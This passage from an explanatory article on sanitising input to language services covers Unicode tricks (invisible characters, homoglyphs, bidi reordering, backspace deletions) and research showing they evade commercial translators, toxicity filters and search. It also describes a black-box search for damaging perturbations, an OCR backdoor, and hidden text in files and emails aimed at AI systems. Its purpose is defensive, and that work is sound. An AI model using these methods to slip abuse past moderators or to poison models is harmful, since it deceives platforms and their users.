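# Input sanitisation for language services: lessons from attacks on commercial translation and web search

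## Why text needs checking before a machine reads it

Input sanitisation is the practice of checking, converting or rejecting untrusted input before a program acts on it. Programmers have long applied it to web forms and databases. Services that translate, moderate, search or answer questions also take in text from strangers, but their builders have often skipped this step. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues attacked eight language systems, including commercial products from Google and Microsoft, and every one was vulnerable to at least some of their methods.

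A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, which software draws as shapes on a screen. Different sequences can produce the same shapes. Translation models and search engines process the numbers rather than the shapes, so the attacks use messages that look ordinary to a person but that the machine processes as different text.

### From stored numbers to a picture

Almost all modern text follows Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number, called its code point. Code points are written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal value. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, which looks the same in most fonts, is U+0430. In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) counts 143,859 characters in 154 scripts, and later versions of Unicode have added more. Besides letters, digits and emoji, Unicode includes control characters, which have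 no shape of their own and control how the text around them is displayed.

Files and networks carry bytes, so code points must then be encoded as bytes. The most common encoding is UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. According to web scans that Boucher cites, 97% of the ten million most visited websites used it in 2021.

| Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|---|
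| Latin a | U+0061 | 61 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | D0 B0 |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | E2 80 8B |
| Grinning face emoji | U+1F600 | F0 9F 98 80 |

To show the text, software works through these steps in reverse. It decodes the bytes into code points, looks up the character each one represents, applies any control characters, and draws a shape, called a glyph, for each remaining character. A font is a collection of glyphs, and no font has to cover all of Unicode. Where a glyph is missing, most systems draw a small box or a question mark, so an attacker cannot hide text just by choosing obscure characters. Text in Linear B, a script of ancient Greece, would appear as a row of boxes on many screens.

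Displaying text on a screen loses information. A reader cannot tell from the screen which of two identical-looking characters the file contains, or whether there are invisible characters between the visible ones.

### Four ways to alter text without altering its appearance

Boucher and colleagues define an imperceptible perturbation as a change to a text's encoding that leaves its displayed form the same, or so similar that an average reader using a common font would not notice the difference. They distinguish four kinds.

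| Kind | Stored characters | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | m, o, U+200B, n, e, y | money |
| Homoglyph | p, U+0430, y, p, a, l | paypal |
| Reordering | U+202E, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1234 |
| Deletion | f, o, X, U+0008, o, l | fool |

An invisible character is a valid character with no visible glyph. The zero-width space in the table marks a place where a line may break, which is useful in scripts that do not put spaces between words. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of attacks on commercial text-analysis services, identified 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could use. Because these characters take up no room, any number of them can be added without changing how the text looks. The title of *Bad Characters*, for example, contains a thousand of them.

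Homoglyphs are characters that look the same or nearly the same. How similar they look depends on the font, and some pairs come from a single alphabet, such as lower-case l and capital I. The number of altered versions of a string grows very quickly with its length. If the first character has k₁ look-alikes, the second k₂ and so on, there are (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)… − 1 altered versions, because each character can change independently. *Cutting through the Confusion* (Holgers, Watson and Gribble, 2006) gives a count of more than 32 trillion for "Microsoft Corporation", which is far too many for a filter to list one by one.

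Reorderings use directional controls, which are invisible characters that overrule Unicode's usual layout of text. That layout follows the Bidirectional or "bidi" Algorithm, which handles text that mixes right-to-left scripts, such as Hebrew and Arabic, with left-to-right ones, such as English. The control character U+202E forces the characters after it to run from right to left, so a stored 4321 appears as 1234. By nesting such controls, Boucher and colleagues can produce 2ⁿ⁻¹ different stored orders for a string of n characters, or eight for a four-digit number, all with the same appearance.

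Deletions depend on backspace, delete and carriage return, control characters that predate Unicode and come from the teletype standards of the 1960s. Some displays still act on them, so a program prints the X, the backspace removes it, and the reader sees "fool". It is less clear how widely this works. *Bad Characters* describes deletion attacks as generally independent of platform, but the project's website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, calls them platform-dependent and gives Python's print command as a place where they work. Deletions also tend not to survive copying and pasting, because most systems leave deleted text off the clipboard, so an attacker usually has to send the bytes straight to the service.

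Invisible characters and homoglyphs survive transmission better than the other kinds of imperceptible change. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam detection on mobile phones, sent altered messages over SMS and its successor, RCS. Both kinds arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones, and the study used only these two in its imperceptible attacks.

### A sentence inside a translation system

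Suppose someone gives the sentence "Send money to account 1234" to a service that translates English into French. The service receives bytes and decodes them into code points. It usually doesn't render the sentence as an image, so later stages can't check how it looks.

The tokeniser then cuts the sequence into pieces and looks up the number for each piece in a fixed dictionary. Early systems used whole words and replaced any word that had not occurred in the training text with a general marker, which indicated only that a word was there. Most current systems use subword units. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts from small units and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text. A frequent word such as "money" becomes one unit, and a rare word becomes several. The model turns each number into a list of learned values and computes a sequence of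 French units from them, which the service joins into a sentence.

If someone inserts a zero-width space in the middle of the word "money", the sentence containing it looks the same, but the word no longer matches its dictionary entry. The tokeniser may produce "mo", an unknown-word marker and "ney", so the model has to translate three fragments instead of a common noun.

Some tokenisers avoid the unknown-word marker through byte fallback, which breaks an unfamiliar character into its UTF-8 bytes. The dictionary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes. The zero-width space becomes three units, E2, 80 and 8B. This keeps all the information, but "money" still reaches the model in pieces. Other tokenisers discard certain invisible characters, which is probably why invisible characters had no effect on a few of the classifiers that Boucher and colleagues tested.

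Homoglyphs cause a related failure. The model may have learned the Cyrillic letter а from Russian text, but it has rarely seen it inside an English word, and the letter's code, U+0430, doesn't indicate that it looks like the Latin a, U+0061. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already pointed out that language models had no built-in measure of how alike two characters look, apart from some systems built for scripts such as Chinese and Korean. In 2021, Google Translate returned the Russian word for "father" when a single a in "paypal" was replaced with the Cyrillic а.

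A translation of text containing a directional control character can be fluent but wrong. Boucher and colleagues stored an account number as U+202E followed by 4321, so an English reader saw 1234, but the French translation said to send the money to account 4321. Boucher explains that models often treat an isolated control character as unknown and drop it, which leaves the digits in their stored order. Similarly, in a deletion attack, the backspace has no effect on the model's input, so the supposedly erased X stays in the word.

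An error at this stage also spreads to later stages. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the same perturbations to systems that check claims against written evidence. Its optimisation procedure searched for the most damaging changes, and these were often changes to names and main verbs, which link evidence to a claim. They misled the targeted classifier and also disturbed the separate step that retrieves evidence.

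### The same sentence inside a search engine

A search engine indexes web pages before any query arrives. A program called a crawler fetches a page, and an indexer splits its text into terms. For each term, the engine keeps a list of the pages that contain it, so the page with our sentence goes on the lists for "send", "money", "account" and so on. When a query arrives, the engine splits it in the same way, fetches the lists for its terms and ranks the pages on them.

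A search engine matches a query to its index by comparing characters. Unless it first converts the query and the page text to a common form, a page whose "money" contains a zero-width space is indexed under a different term, and a person who types "money" will not find it by that word. The page is missing from the results even though it is public and readable and the engine has a copy.

A hidden character in a search query can also limit the results to pages altered in the same way. Boucher describes a seller of an unproven drug who puts an altered form of the drug's name on several websites and in social media posts. Anyone who copies the name from a post into a search box may get little besides the seller's pages, while anyone who retypes it gets normal results.

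### Earlier encounters in web addresses and spam

All of these tricks predate language models. The earliest homoglyph fraud that Boucher and colleagues found dates from July 2000, when someone registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, and used it to collect PayPal customers' passwords. McCoy (2000) reported the fraud that month in *Scam artist copies PayPal Web site* on Linux.com.

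For some years, look-alike web addresses did less harm than people had feared. Holgers and colleagues recorded nine days of web traffic in a university department and searched for registered look-alikes of the sites its users visited. They found 237, of which 88% used only Latin characters, and none of the 828 computers went to a deceptive one. When they added look-alikes of the 500 most popular websites, the most common use of such an address was to show advertisements, and barely 1% imitated the real site. One department cannot represent the whole internet, and they expected the danger to grow as browsers came to support addresses in other alphabets. Browsers later began to display many mixed-alphabet addresses in a coded form that uses only basic Latin characters, which helps with addresses but does not protect the text of a message.

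Spam filters, which do read the text, met all but the deletion trick in the wild:

- A bug report to SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, came with two copies of one spam message. The filter caught the ordinary copy and passed the one with homoglyphs. The report, SpamAssassin's *Spam filter bypass using homograph letters*, dates from 2012 or earlier.
- Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014) described a phishing email that used a directional control to scramble its stored text.
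- In 2018 the security company Avanan found zero-width characters inside malicious links that had got past the filters of Microsoft's Office 365. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, notes that the use of soft hyphens for the same purpose is far older.
- Also in 2018, SpamAssassin's developers briefly discussed zero-width characters that had turned up in sextortion scams, emails that threaten to publish intimate material unless the victim pays.

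The repairs were often narrow. In January 2019 the developer of another mail filter, rspamd, changed one line of its check for invisible characters, which had covered only U+200B, so that it also covered U+200C (Stakhov, 2019, *Treat 0x200c as zero width space as well*). Two years later, *Fall of Giants* counted 24 such characters. The soft hyphen, U+00AD, is not strictly an invisible character, but most email programs do not display it, and the SANS Internet Storm Center has found it scattered through the subject line of a phishing message.

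Attackers still find characters that filters overlook. Microsoft (2026) wrote a rule to detect tag characters, an invisible range from U+E0000 to U+E007F, because attackers can use them to hide instructions to AI systems in an email. In February 2026 the rule began to catch large numbers of messages. These were ordinary phishing emails on financial themes, whose senders were using the characters to get past mail filters. An early version of the rule also matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain tag characters.

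### What sanitisation means in conventional software

Outside language technology, programmers learned to distrust input through attacks such as SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Imagine a shop's website that asks for a surname and builds its command by pasting the answer between two apostrophes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This asks the database for every order under the name Smith. A visitor can instead enter `x' OR '1'='1`, and the command becomes:

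`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The apostrophe after the x closes the surname early. The database treats the rest as part of the command, and because 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer's orders.

One defence is validation, which means accepting only input that fits a rule. This works well for order numbers, which can be limited to digits, but badly for surnames, because a rule against apostrophes would reject names like O'Brien.

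A program should convert input to a standard form before checking it. For example, web addresses can carry an apostrophe as the code %27. If the program checks for apostrophes before it decodes the address, the dangerous character gets through.

Escaping keeps a special character but marks it as ordinary text. In SQL, programmers usually escape a single quote by doubling it, so `'O''Brien'` stands for the name O'Brien. This works as long as every programmer remembers to do it everywhere.

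The most dependable remedy is to separate data from commands. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database works out the command's structure before it fills the gap, so nothing in the surname can change what the command does.

Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems need to sanitise their input just as conventional applications do, and on their website they compare the problem directly to SQL injection. They were surprised that so many developers had taken no precautions, given how long attackers had been exploiting unchecked input elsewhere. The comparison is fair in that both kinds of program accept a stranger's text without checking that it is what it appears to be. However, SQL injection works by turning data into a command, while a perturbed sentence remains data and causes harm because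 the machine's version differs from the one people saw. Validation and conversion to a standard form therefore carry over well to translation and search. Parameterised queries address the separate problem of data acting as a command, and there is no real equivalent of them for large language models, which take in instructions and data as a single stream of text.

Natural-language text is harder to validate than an order number. An English-only service can reject directional control characters with little disruption, but a service for Arabic or Hebrew readers may need them to display a sentence correctly.

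## What tests on commercial translation and moderation services found

Two studies from 2021 measured how commercial language services respond to text with hidden alterations. In *Fall of Giants*, Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti of the University of Padua put invisible characters into hateful tweets and sent them to twelve services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven of the twelve gave different results for the altered tweets, and in eight the difference was large. Boucher and colleagues tried all four kinds of imperceptible perturbation and used a program to search for the most damaging places to put them, but they ran most of their experiments on open models and sent only small samples to commercial services. The companies may have changed any of these services since 2021.

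### Invisible characters in hateful tweets

Pajola and Conti began with 1,430 tweets that other researchers had labelled as hateful. They used VaderSentiment, a free program that scores words as positive or negative, to find the negative words in each tweet, and dropped tweets where it found none, leaving 1,094. They then made two altered copies of each tweet. In one, they put a single zero-width character in the middle of every negative word. In the other, they put one between every two adjacent letters of those words, so "hate" contained three. All three versions would look the same to a reader.

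This procedure requires no knowledge of the service and no trial and error. Anyone could carry it out with a short script, so the results measure what a crude attack can achieve.

The twelve services return different kinds of output, so Pajola and Conti used several measures. For toxicity and sentiment, they used each service's own score. For translation from English to Italian, they used BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences two translations share. BLEU normally compares a machine translation with a human one, but they compared each service's translation of the altered tweet with its translation of the original, so a value of 1 means that the hidden characters made no difference.

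IBM's Tone Analyzer returns a list of emotions, such as anger and sadness. The score for each altered tweet was the number of emotions that appeared in both its list and the original tweet's list, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the original tweet produced "anger" and "sadness" and the altered one produced only "anger", the score would be 0.5.

The table gives the median for each service, the value that half of the tweets fell below.

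| Service | What the number measures | Original | One character per word | One in every gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | Offensive language | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | Negative sentiment | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | Negative sentiment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | Negative sentiment | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
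| Microsoft Text Analytics | Negative sentiment | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Amazon Translate | Match with original translation | 1 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| IBM Language Translator | Match with original translation | 1 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Google Translate | Match with original translation | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft Translator | Match with original translation | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| IBM Tone Analyzer | Match with original emotions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

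The remaining service, IBM's Personality Insights, estimates five personality traits from a person's writing. Pajola and Conti gave it each set of tweets as one body of text. Inserting one hidden character per negative word changed its estimates of openness and conscientiousness, and inserting one in every gap between characters moved all five estimates close to zero. They made only one comparison for each set, so the results can't show how often the service would misjudge a real person's writing.

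The sentiment services were affected most. Inserting one hidden character per negative word lowered Microsoft's median negativity score for hateful tweets from 0.95 to 0.24, so a typical hateful tweet was rated mildly negative instead of strongly negative. Amazon Comprehend was the only one of the twelve services to resist both alterations.

The two toxicity detectors also held up fairly well. Pajola and Conti describe them as highly resistant but still class them as vulnerable, because their test counted any shift in the scores. Whether a shift matters in practice depends on the score above which a website hides comments. A site that hides every comment Perspective scores above 0.9 would hide at least half of the original tweets, whose median score was 0.95, but let through at least half of the altered ones. With a limit of 0.8, it would still hide at least half of the altered tweets.

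The translation figures also need careful reading, because BLEU penalises small changes heavily in short texts. A six-word sentence contains only three four-word sequences, and changing its third word breaks all of them. A low score can therefore mean that the translation's meaning changed, or only that its wording did.

Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you" when Pajola and Conti put a hidden character in each of the fifteen gaps between its characters. The original sentence has 16 characters, but Google's own counter showed 31. Pajola and Conti had not aimed for that translation. An attacker using their method can damage a translation but can't control what replaces it.

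### Why some services resisted

Pajola and Conti couldn't look inside the commercial services, so they trained their own classifiers on 1.6 million tweets, half positive and half negative. Each classifier read text either as words or as single characters, and either discarded any word or character missing from its dictionary or replaced it with an unknown marker. The researchers then altered about 75,000 negative tweets and counted how many each classifier mistook for positive.

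| Neural network reads | Treatment of unknown items | Original | One character per word | One in every gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Discards them | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Characters | Marks them as unknown | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Words | Discards them | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Words | Marks them as unknown | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

The network that read characters and discarded unknown ones was immune. It dropped the hidden characters, which left the letters h, a, t and e in their usual order. Its error rate should then have stayed the same, but it fell slightly, and Pajola and Conti don't explain why.

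Discarding unknown items did not protect a network that read whole words. The network dropped the entire altered word, so "I hate this album" became "I this album" and lost the word that made it negative. Two simpler classifiers, which counted short sequences of characters or words, also made more mistakes under both alterations.

From these results, Pajola and Conti inferred that the toxicity detectors read text character by character and may discard characters they don't recognise. This would make sense for services that handle social media posts, which are full of misspellings. It is still a guess, made without access to the services' internals. Pajola and Conti also could not explain why a single hidden character per word had little effect on Amazon's and IBM's translators but a clear effect on Google's and Microsoft's.

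VaderSentiment gave the original tweets a median negativity score of 0.35 and both altered sets a median of zero. The most direct repair, removing the zero-width characters before scoring, restored the original distribution of scores.

### How a program searched for better attacks

Boucher and colleagues assumed that the attacker has unlimited attempts and black-box access, which means being able to send text to a system and see its output but not its inner workings. Any customer of a commercial service has black-box access.

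They limited each attack with a perturbation budget, the number of imperceptible changes allowed in one text, and repeated every experiment with budgets from zero to five. One unit of budget paid for one of the following:

- an invisible character, chosen from U+200B, U+200C and U+200D
- the replacement of one character with a homoglyph from a list that the Unicode Consortium publishes
- a swap of two neighbouring characters, with directional controls to restore their displayed order
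- an extra visible character followed by a backspace.

The same budget can add very different amounts of hidden material, depending on the method. A swap requires ten control characters, so five swaps add fifty, while inserting five invisible characters adds only five. A fair comparison between the methods has to allow for this difference.

A short sentence already offers too many combinations of places and characters to try them all. The researchers used differential evolution, a method that improves a set of candidate solutions over several rounds. It works like this:

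1. The program creates 32 altered versions of the text at random. A list of numbers describes each version, recording which changes it contains and where.
2. It sends each version to the system and scores the output.
3. For each version, it builds a rival from three others. Where a, b and c are the matching numbers in those three, the rival's number is a + F × (b − c), and F sets the size of the step. The rival keeps some of the old version's numbers.
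4. It scores the rival and keeps it if it does at least as well as the old version.
5. After at most ten rounds, it returns the best version it has found.

For translation, the program scored each altered text by the edit distance between its translation and the translation of the original. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The program searched for alterations that made this distance as large as possible. An attacker who wants a particular output can instead have the program minimise the distance between the altered text's translation and that output.

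An attack that runs ten rounds with 32 candidates can take 352 outputs for one altered text, 32 for the starting versions and 32 in each round. An operator who watches for hundreds of nearly identical requests might notice it. Ten rounds is a short search, and Boucher treats the results as a lower bound because a longer search would probably find more damaging alterations.

*Fact-Saboteurs* later used the same kind of search against its fact-checking classifier. It replaced the edit distance with the classifier's score for the correct verdict and searched for changes that minimised this score.

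The experiments covered eight systems:

| Task | System | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Facebook's open English–French model | 500 |
| Translation | Google Translate and Microsoft Azure | 20 |
| Toxicity | IBM's open Toxic Content Classifier | 250 |
| Toxicity | Google's Perspective | 50 |
| Entailment | Facebook's open RoBERTa model | 500, or 100 for chosen labels |
| Finding names | Open BERT model | 500 |
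| Emotion | Open DistilBERT model | 500 |

### Damaged translations

The Facebook model took the most work to attack, at an average of about seven minutes for each altered sentence. Its translations got further from the originals with each extra change, in an approximately straight line, and reorderings moved them furthest. Boucher and colleagues also compared the translations with human reference translations, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. They published the averages as graphs and printed exact values only for one sentence, "And I think about my father". It shows the progression well:

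| Invisible characters | BLEU | The French translation, in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it is an end of the road for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that the worry about my body fat worries her. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. |
| 4 | 1.9 | "Parent", repeated many times around the words "I think that a" |
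| 5 | 0.9 | "And", repeated dozens of times, then a few fragments |

The early errors occurred because hidden characters split English words. The first split "about" into "a" and "bout", and *bout*, a French word for an end or a piece, appeared in the translation. With two changes, one hidden character split "father" into "fat" and "her", and the French translation mentioned body fat. With further changes, the translation no longer conveyed the original sentence.

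The table also shows a weakness in scoring attacks by edit distance, which favours long and obviously broken output, such as a page of repeated words. That is a serious fault in a translation service, but readers will notice it. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, like the one with a single hidden character, could do more harm while scoring lower. The experiments measured how badly an attacker can damage a translation, but not how often an attacker could produce a believable false translation of their choice.

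A single homoglyph can cause a less obvious error. When one of the two Latin a's (U+0061) in "paypal" was replaced with the Cyrillic а (U+0430), Google Translate turned the brand name, which should have passed through unchanged, into the Russian word for "father". The altered name still has six code points, but its length in UTF-8 rises from six bytes to seven.

This error may have occurred because a Cyrillic letter is strong evidence of Russian, and the everyday Russian word for father, папа, is pronounced "papa". The example required no search to produce, but a single word doesn't show how often such errors occurred.

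Boucher and colleagues had to pay for every translation in their systematic tests on Google Translate and Microsoft Azure, so they limited the sample to 20 sentences, each input to under 50 characters, and the search to three rounds. Translation quality fell on both services as the number of perturbations allowed grew. This shows that the attack works on commercial services, but the sample is too small to estimate the average damage reliably. The results also may not hold for long documents, where the surrounding text might help the model recover.

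The most important result from these small samples is that altered sentences found using one service also worked against the other. The researchers gave Microsoft the sentences that the program had found for Google, and gave Google those found for Microsoft. Both services translated them noticeably worse than the unaltered originals. An attacker could therefore do all the searching on one system and send the finished text to another, where the operator would see only a single request. The two services don't need to share a model for this to happen, because any system that splits up text without removing the hidden characters is likely to make errors in similar places.

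### Toxic comments that passed as harmless

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a comment is abusive, and a website can use that estimate to hide the comment or send it to a human moderator. An attacker wants the classifier to miss abuse that people can still read.

Boucher and colleagues took 250 toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia discussions and altered them to deceive IBM's classifier. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut its performance by up to 75%. Each attack took 18 seconds on average, far less than an attack on the translation model. In one example, a sentence's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the sentence still looked the same.

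The researchers repeated the test on Perspective with 50 sentences. With a sample this small, a measured detection rate of 50% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The test supports the claim that hidden changes could get abuse past Perspective, but it is too small to estimate precisely how much would get through.

In both tests, the attacker could see the classifier's probabilities and use them to guide the search. A person posting on a website usually learns only whether the comment appeared. But because Google offered Perspective to outside developers, that person could send trial comments to it directly and then post the version that worked.

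Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the models that found names and recognised emotions. This is probably because the tokenisers discard such characters, but Boucher and colleagues also suggest that the characters may have appeared in the training text and the models learned to ignore them. Pajola and Conti's experiment supports the tokeniser explanation, since their immune classifier was the one that discarded unknown characters. The explanation also fits the name-finding and emotion models, which may well prepare text in the same way because one is BERT and the other is DistilBERT, a smaller version of it.

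These models were immune only to the three invisible characters tested. They failed against homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions, so an operator who tested a service with zero-width spaces alone could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Perspective is a less clear case, since invisible characters lowered its median score in Pajola and Conti's test. The lowered scores might still count as toxic, so a test that only checks whether the label changed could miss the effect.

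In the deletion experiments, a program sent backspaces directly to each system. Someone who posts abuse with a script can do the same, but the abuse also has to display correctly on the page, and it may not. Deletions rarely survive copying, so the translation results apply mainly to software that passes stored text straight to a translator.

### Choosing the wrong answer

In the translation and toxicity tests, Boucher and colleagues checked whether hidden changes could make a system fail. In other experiments, they tried to make classifiers give a particular wrong answer.

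One task was entailment, which involves classifying how two sentences relate. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument", contradicts "The man has no instrument", and is neutral towards "The man is a teacher". Facebook's RoBERTa model sorts pairs of sentences into these three categories. A single change considerably reduced its accuracy when the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a specific one.

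For the harder task, the researchers took 100 sentences and tried to force each of the three labels in turn. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts. This rate overstates the attack's effect because one of the three labels was always the correct one, so they expected about a third of attempts to succeed without any changes. If every attempt to get the correct label worked, an overall rate of 80% means that the attack produced a chosen wrong label about 70% of the time, which is still high for changes that no reader can see.

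The attack worked almost as well without the model's probabilities. When the attacker saw only the final label, the success rate was 79.6%, about one fewer success per 300 attempts than with the probabilities. The gap was somewhat larger with smaller budgets. Hiding the probabilities from customers would therefore do little to protect commercial services.

Attacks on the other two models had similar success rates. Those on the BERT model, which marks names of people, places and organisations, succeeded in up to 90.2% of attempts with five changes. However, an attack counted as a success if at least one piece of the output carried the chosen label, so a sentence that already contained a person's name would pass the test for "person" before anyone altered it. Attacks on the DistilBERT model, which chooses between six emotions, succeeded in up to 79.2% of attempts.

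Researchers had been attacking language models for years with misspellings and synonyms, which a careful reader can notice. Boucher and colleagues compared their imperceptible changes with five of these older attacks on the entailment model. With up to ten changes allowed, the imperceptible ones were about as effective, and an attacker could make more than ten without changing how the text looks.

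### Inputs that slow a system down

Attackers can also use hidden characters to create sponge examples, which are inputs that take a machine-learning system unusually long to process. If they send enough of these inputs, a service may become slow or unavailable for other users.

An attacker can slow a model down without changing how the text looks. They can add invisible characters, which give the model more text to process, or keep the number of characters the same and replace letters with homoglyphs that take longer to process. The output can add to the delay. Translation models usually produce their output one unit at a time, so a sentence that triggers a long run of repeated words takes longer than normal to translate.

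Boucher and colleagues used the same search to maximise running time. They tested 500 sentences on Facebook's translation model and found reorderings the most effective in several respects. The scale on their graph of average slowdown goes up to twelve times the normal running time. An earlier study of sponge examples, by Shumailov and others, had achieved larger slowdowns by inserting Chinese characters into Russian text, but anyone looking at that text would notice something wrong.

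The researchers timed a model on their own computers. They did not overload a commercial service, and they suggest only that such an attack may be feasible. A provider can also stop a translation that runs too long or refuse a text with too many characters. A character limit helps here only if it counts stored characters, because a count of visible characters would miss the padding.

### The services since 2021

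Google's Jigsaw unit plans to close Perspective after 31 December 2026, so the Perspective results will soon describe a service that no longer exists. The service was handling about 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to the website OODA Loop. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites the progress of AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw set February 2026 as the deadline for new access requests, and it is not helping customers move directly to another service.

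Some websites are replacing Perspective API with general language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, people who run Discourse forums asked what to use after the closure, and one reply pointed them to Discourse's AI and automation features. A new moderation system may split text differently from Perspective, so the 2021 scores aren't a reliable guide to how it will respond to a hidden character.

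The program garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, now includes tests based on *Bad Characters*. It generates versions of a prompt with invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions, so an operator can try all four on a current model instead of relying on results from 2021.

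## Deciding which text to check and what to allow

Before writing a filter, developers need a list of every place where text enters the service and a rule for each kind of suspicious character. Both take some work, because text arrives in files and images as well as typed input, and most of the characters that attackers misuse also have legitimate uses.

### Where text enters

| Route | Who controls the text | Who suffers if someone alters it |
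|---|---|---|
| Web form | The person who submits it | Other users, such as the target of an abusive comment |
| Programming interface | The customer's software, which may pass on text from strangers | The customer and its own users |
| Pasted text | Whoever wrote the original | The person who pastes it |
| Crawled web page | The page's owner, and anyone who can comment on it | People who search, and owners of competing pages |
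| PDF or office file | The file's author | Anyone who relies on a summary of it |
| Text read from an image | The image's maker and the supplier of the recognition software | Users of every later step |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | The person who asked the question |
| Training data | The authors of the collected text | Every later user of the model |

Developers often check web form input in the browser. An attacker can skip the browser and send bytes straight to the server, so the check has to run on the server too.

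The person who submits a text may not know that it contains hidden characters. Boucher found that directional controls survive copying and pasting in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems. A bank customer who pastes an account number from a fraudulent invoice may therefore also paste the fraudster's hidden characters. If the bank treats this customer as an attacker, it will block the victim of the fraud.

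Some authors hide characters in their own work for a good reason. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) proposes that authors mark their documents with invisible characters so they can tell whether a model was trained on them. The marks in blog posts and articles survived copying and extraction from the page's source code. Marks in PDFs were less reliable. Of 130 characters tested, 20 stayed invisible and recoverable in one font, but only two did in Helvetica. A PDF's font may therefore strip out hidden characters as a side effect.

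Files can also hide ordinary letters. A Word document can contain text formatted as hidden, and *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) used this to plant a false claim that a company held a SOC 2 Type II certification, which involves a security audit. People who opened the document normally did not see the claim, but two programs that extract text from Word files, markitdown and python-docx, included it in the text they extracted. Some extractors also miss visible text. They skip footers, footnotes and text boxes, so a model's answer can leave out a condition that readers can see on the page.

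PDFs and web pages offer more ways to hide text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes instructions in HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and fonts altered so that the letters on the page differ from the letters in the file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested a PDF safety filter that removed text of almost no size and text on hidden layers but missed text hidden in other ways. A rule about permitted characters can't catch any of this, because every character is ordinary. The service has to compare the extracted text with the page as displayed, or read the page as an image.

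Some services look up passages in a collection and give them to a language model with the user's question. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a set of tests for such systems, places an optional cleaning step before indexing, so every search method uses the same cleaned passages. An operator who adds a filter to an existing service also needs to clean the documents already in the index.

Training data is also worth checking, because a model trained on altered text may keep the resulting fault until someone retrains it, whereas a hidden character in a request harms only that request.

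### Text that the service produces itself

Checking text as it enters a service does not cover text that the service's own components create. For example, a moderation service may use text recognition (OCR) to turn an image of text into characters it can check. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) trained OCR models to add invisible characters to their output.

They did this with a backdoor, a response that a model learns in training and gives only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger was a small patch of pixels on a letter "a" or just to its right. When the patch appeared, the model was supposed to output "a" followed by a zero-width character. An image of the word "hate" with the patch would produce the same kind of altered word that Pajola and Conti had tested in 2021.

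An attacker could plant a backdoor by supplying part of the training data or by publishing a finished model for others to download. The researchers made 5,000 images of sentences from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts. They replaced 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of these with poisoned images, which contained the trigger, and tried four versions of the trigger. They trained three models with the OCR program Calamari for each combination of trigger and percentage, 60 in total.

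The reported success rate of about 90% needs some unpacking. The researchers calculated it as

success = (T + (100 − E)) / 2

where T is the percentage of triggers that the model recognised and E is the percentage of visible characters that it got wrong. A model with no backdoor recognises no triggers but reads nearly every letter correctly, so it already scores close to 50. A score of 90 means that T was 80 + E, or at least 80% of the triggers. How much poisoning this takes is unclear, because the paper's conclusion gives results for rates of 40% and 60%, which are not among the five it lists as tested.

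The models made only slightly more errors on clean images as the share of poisoned images rose, so a buyer who tested a model on clean images would probably not notice the backdoor. The attack worked better with patches beside a letter than with patches on top of it, and better on italic fonts than on bold ones.

The visible letters are correct, so the service only needs to remove misplaced zero-width characters after text recognition to undo the attack.

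Other steps create characters too. Decoding turns `&#8203;` in a web page into a zero-width space, just as it turns %27 in a web address into an apostrophe. The character U+FEFF often appears at the start of a file to indicate its encoding, and a program that joins two such files without removing the second file's U+FEFF leaves it in the middle of the text. The check should therefore run after the last step that changes the text and before the first decision based on it.

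### Characters with honest uses

An operator could avoid most of these attacks by accepting only unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. Few public services can do this. As *Fall of Giants* points out, people on social networks constantly use characters outside that set, such as emoji. Many of the invisible characters are necessary as well:

| Character | Honest use | Possible effect of removing it |
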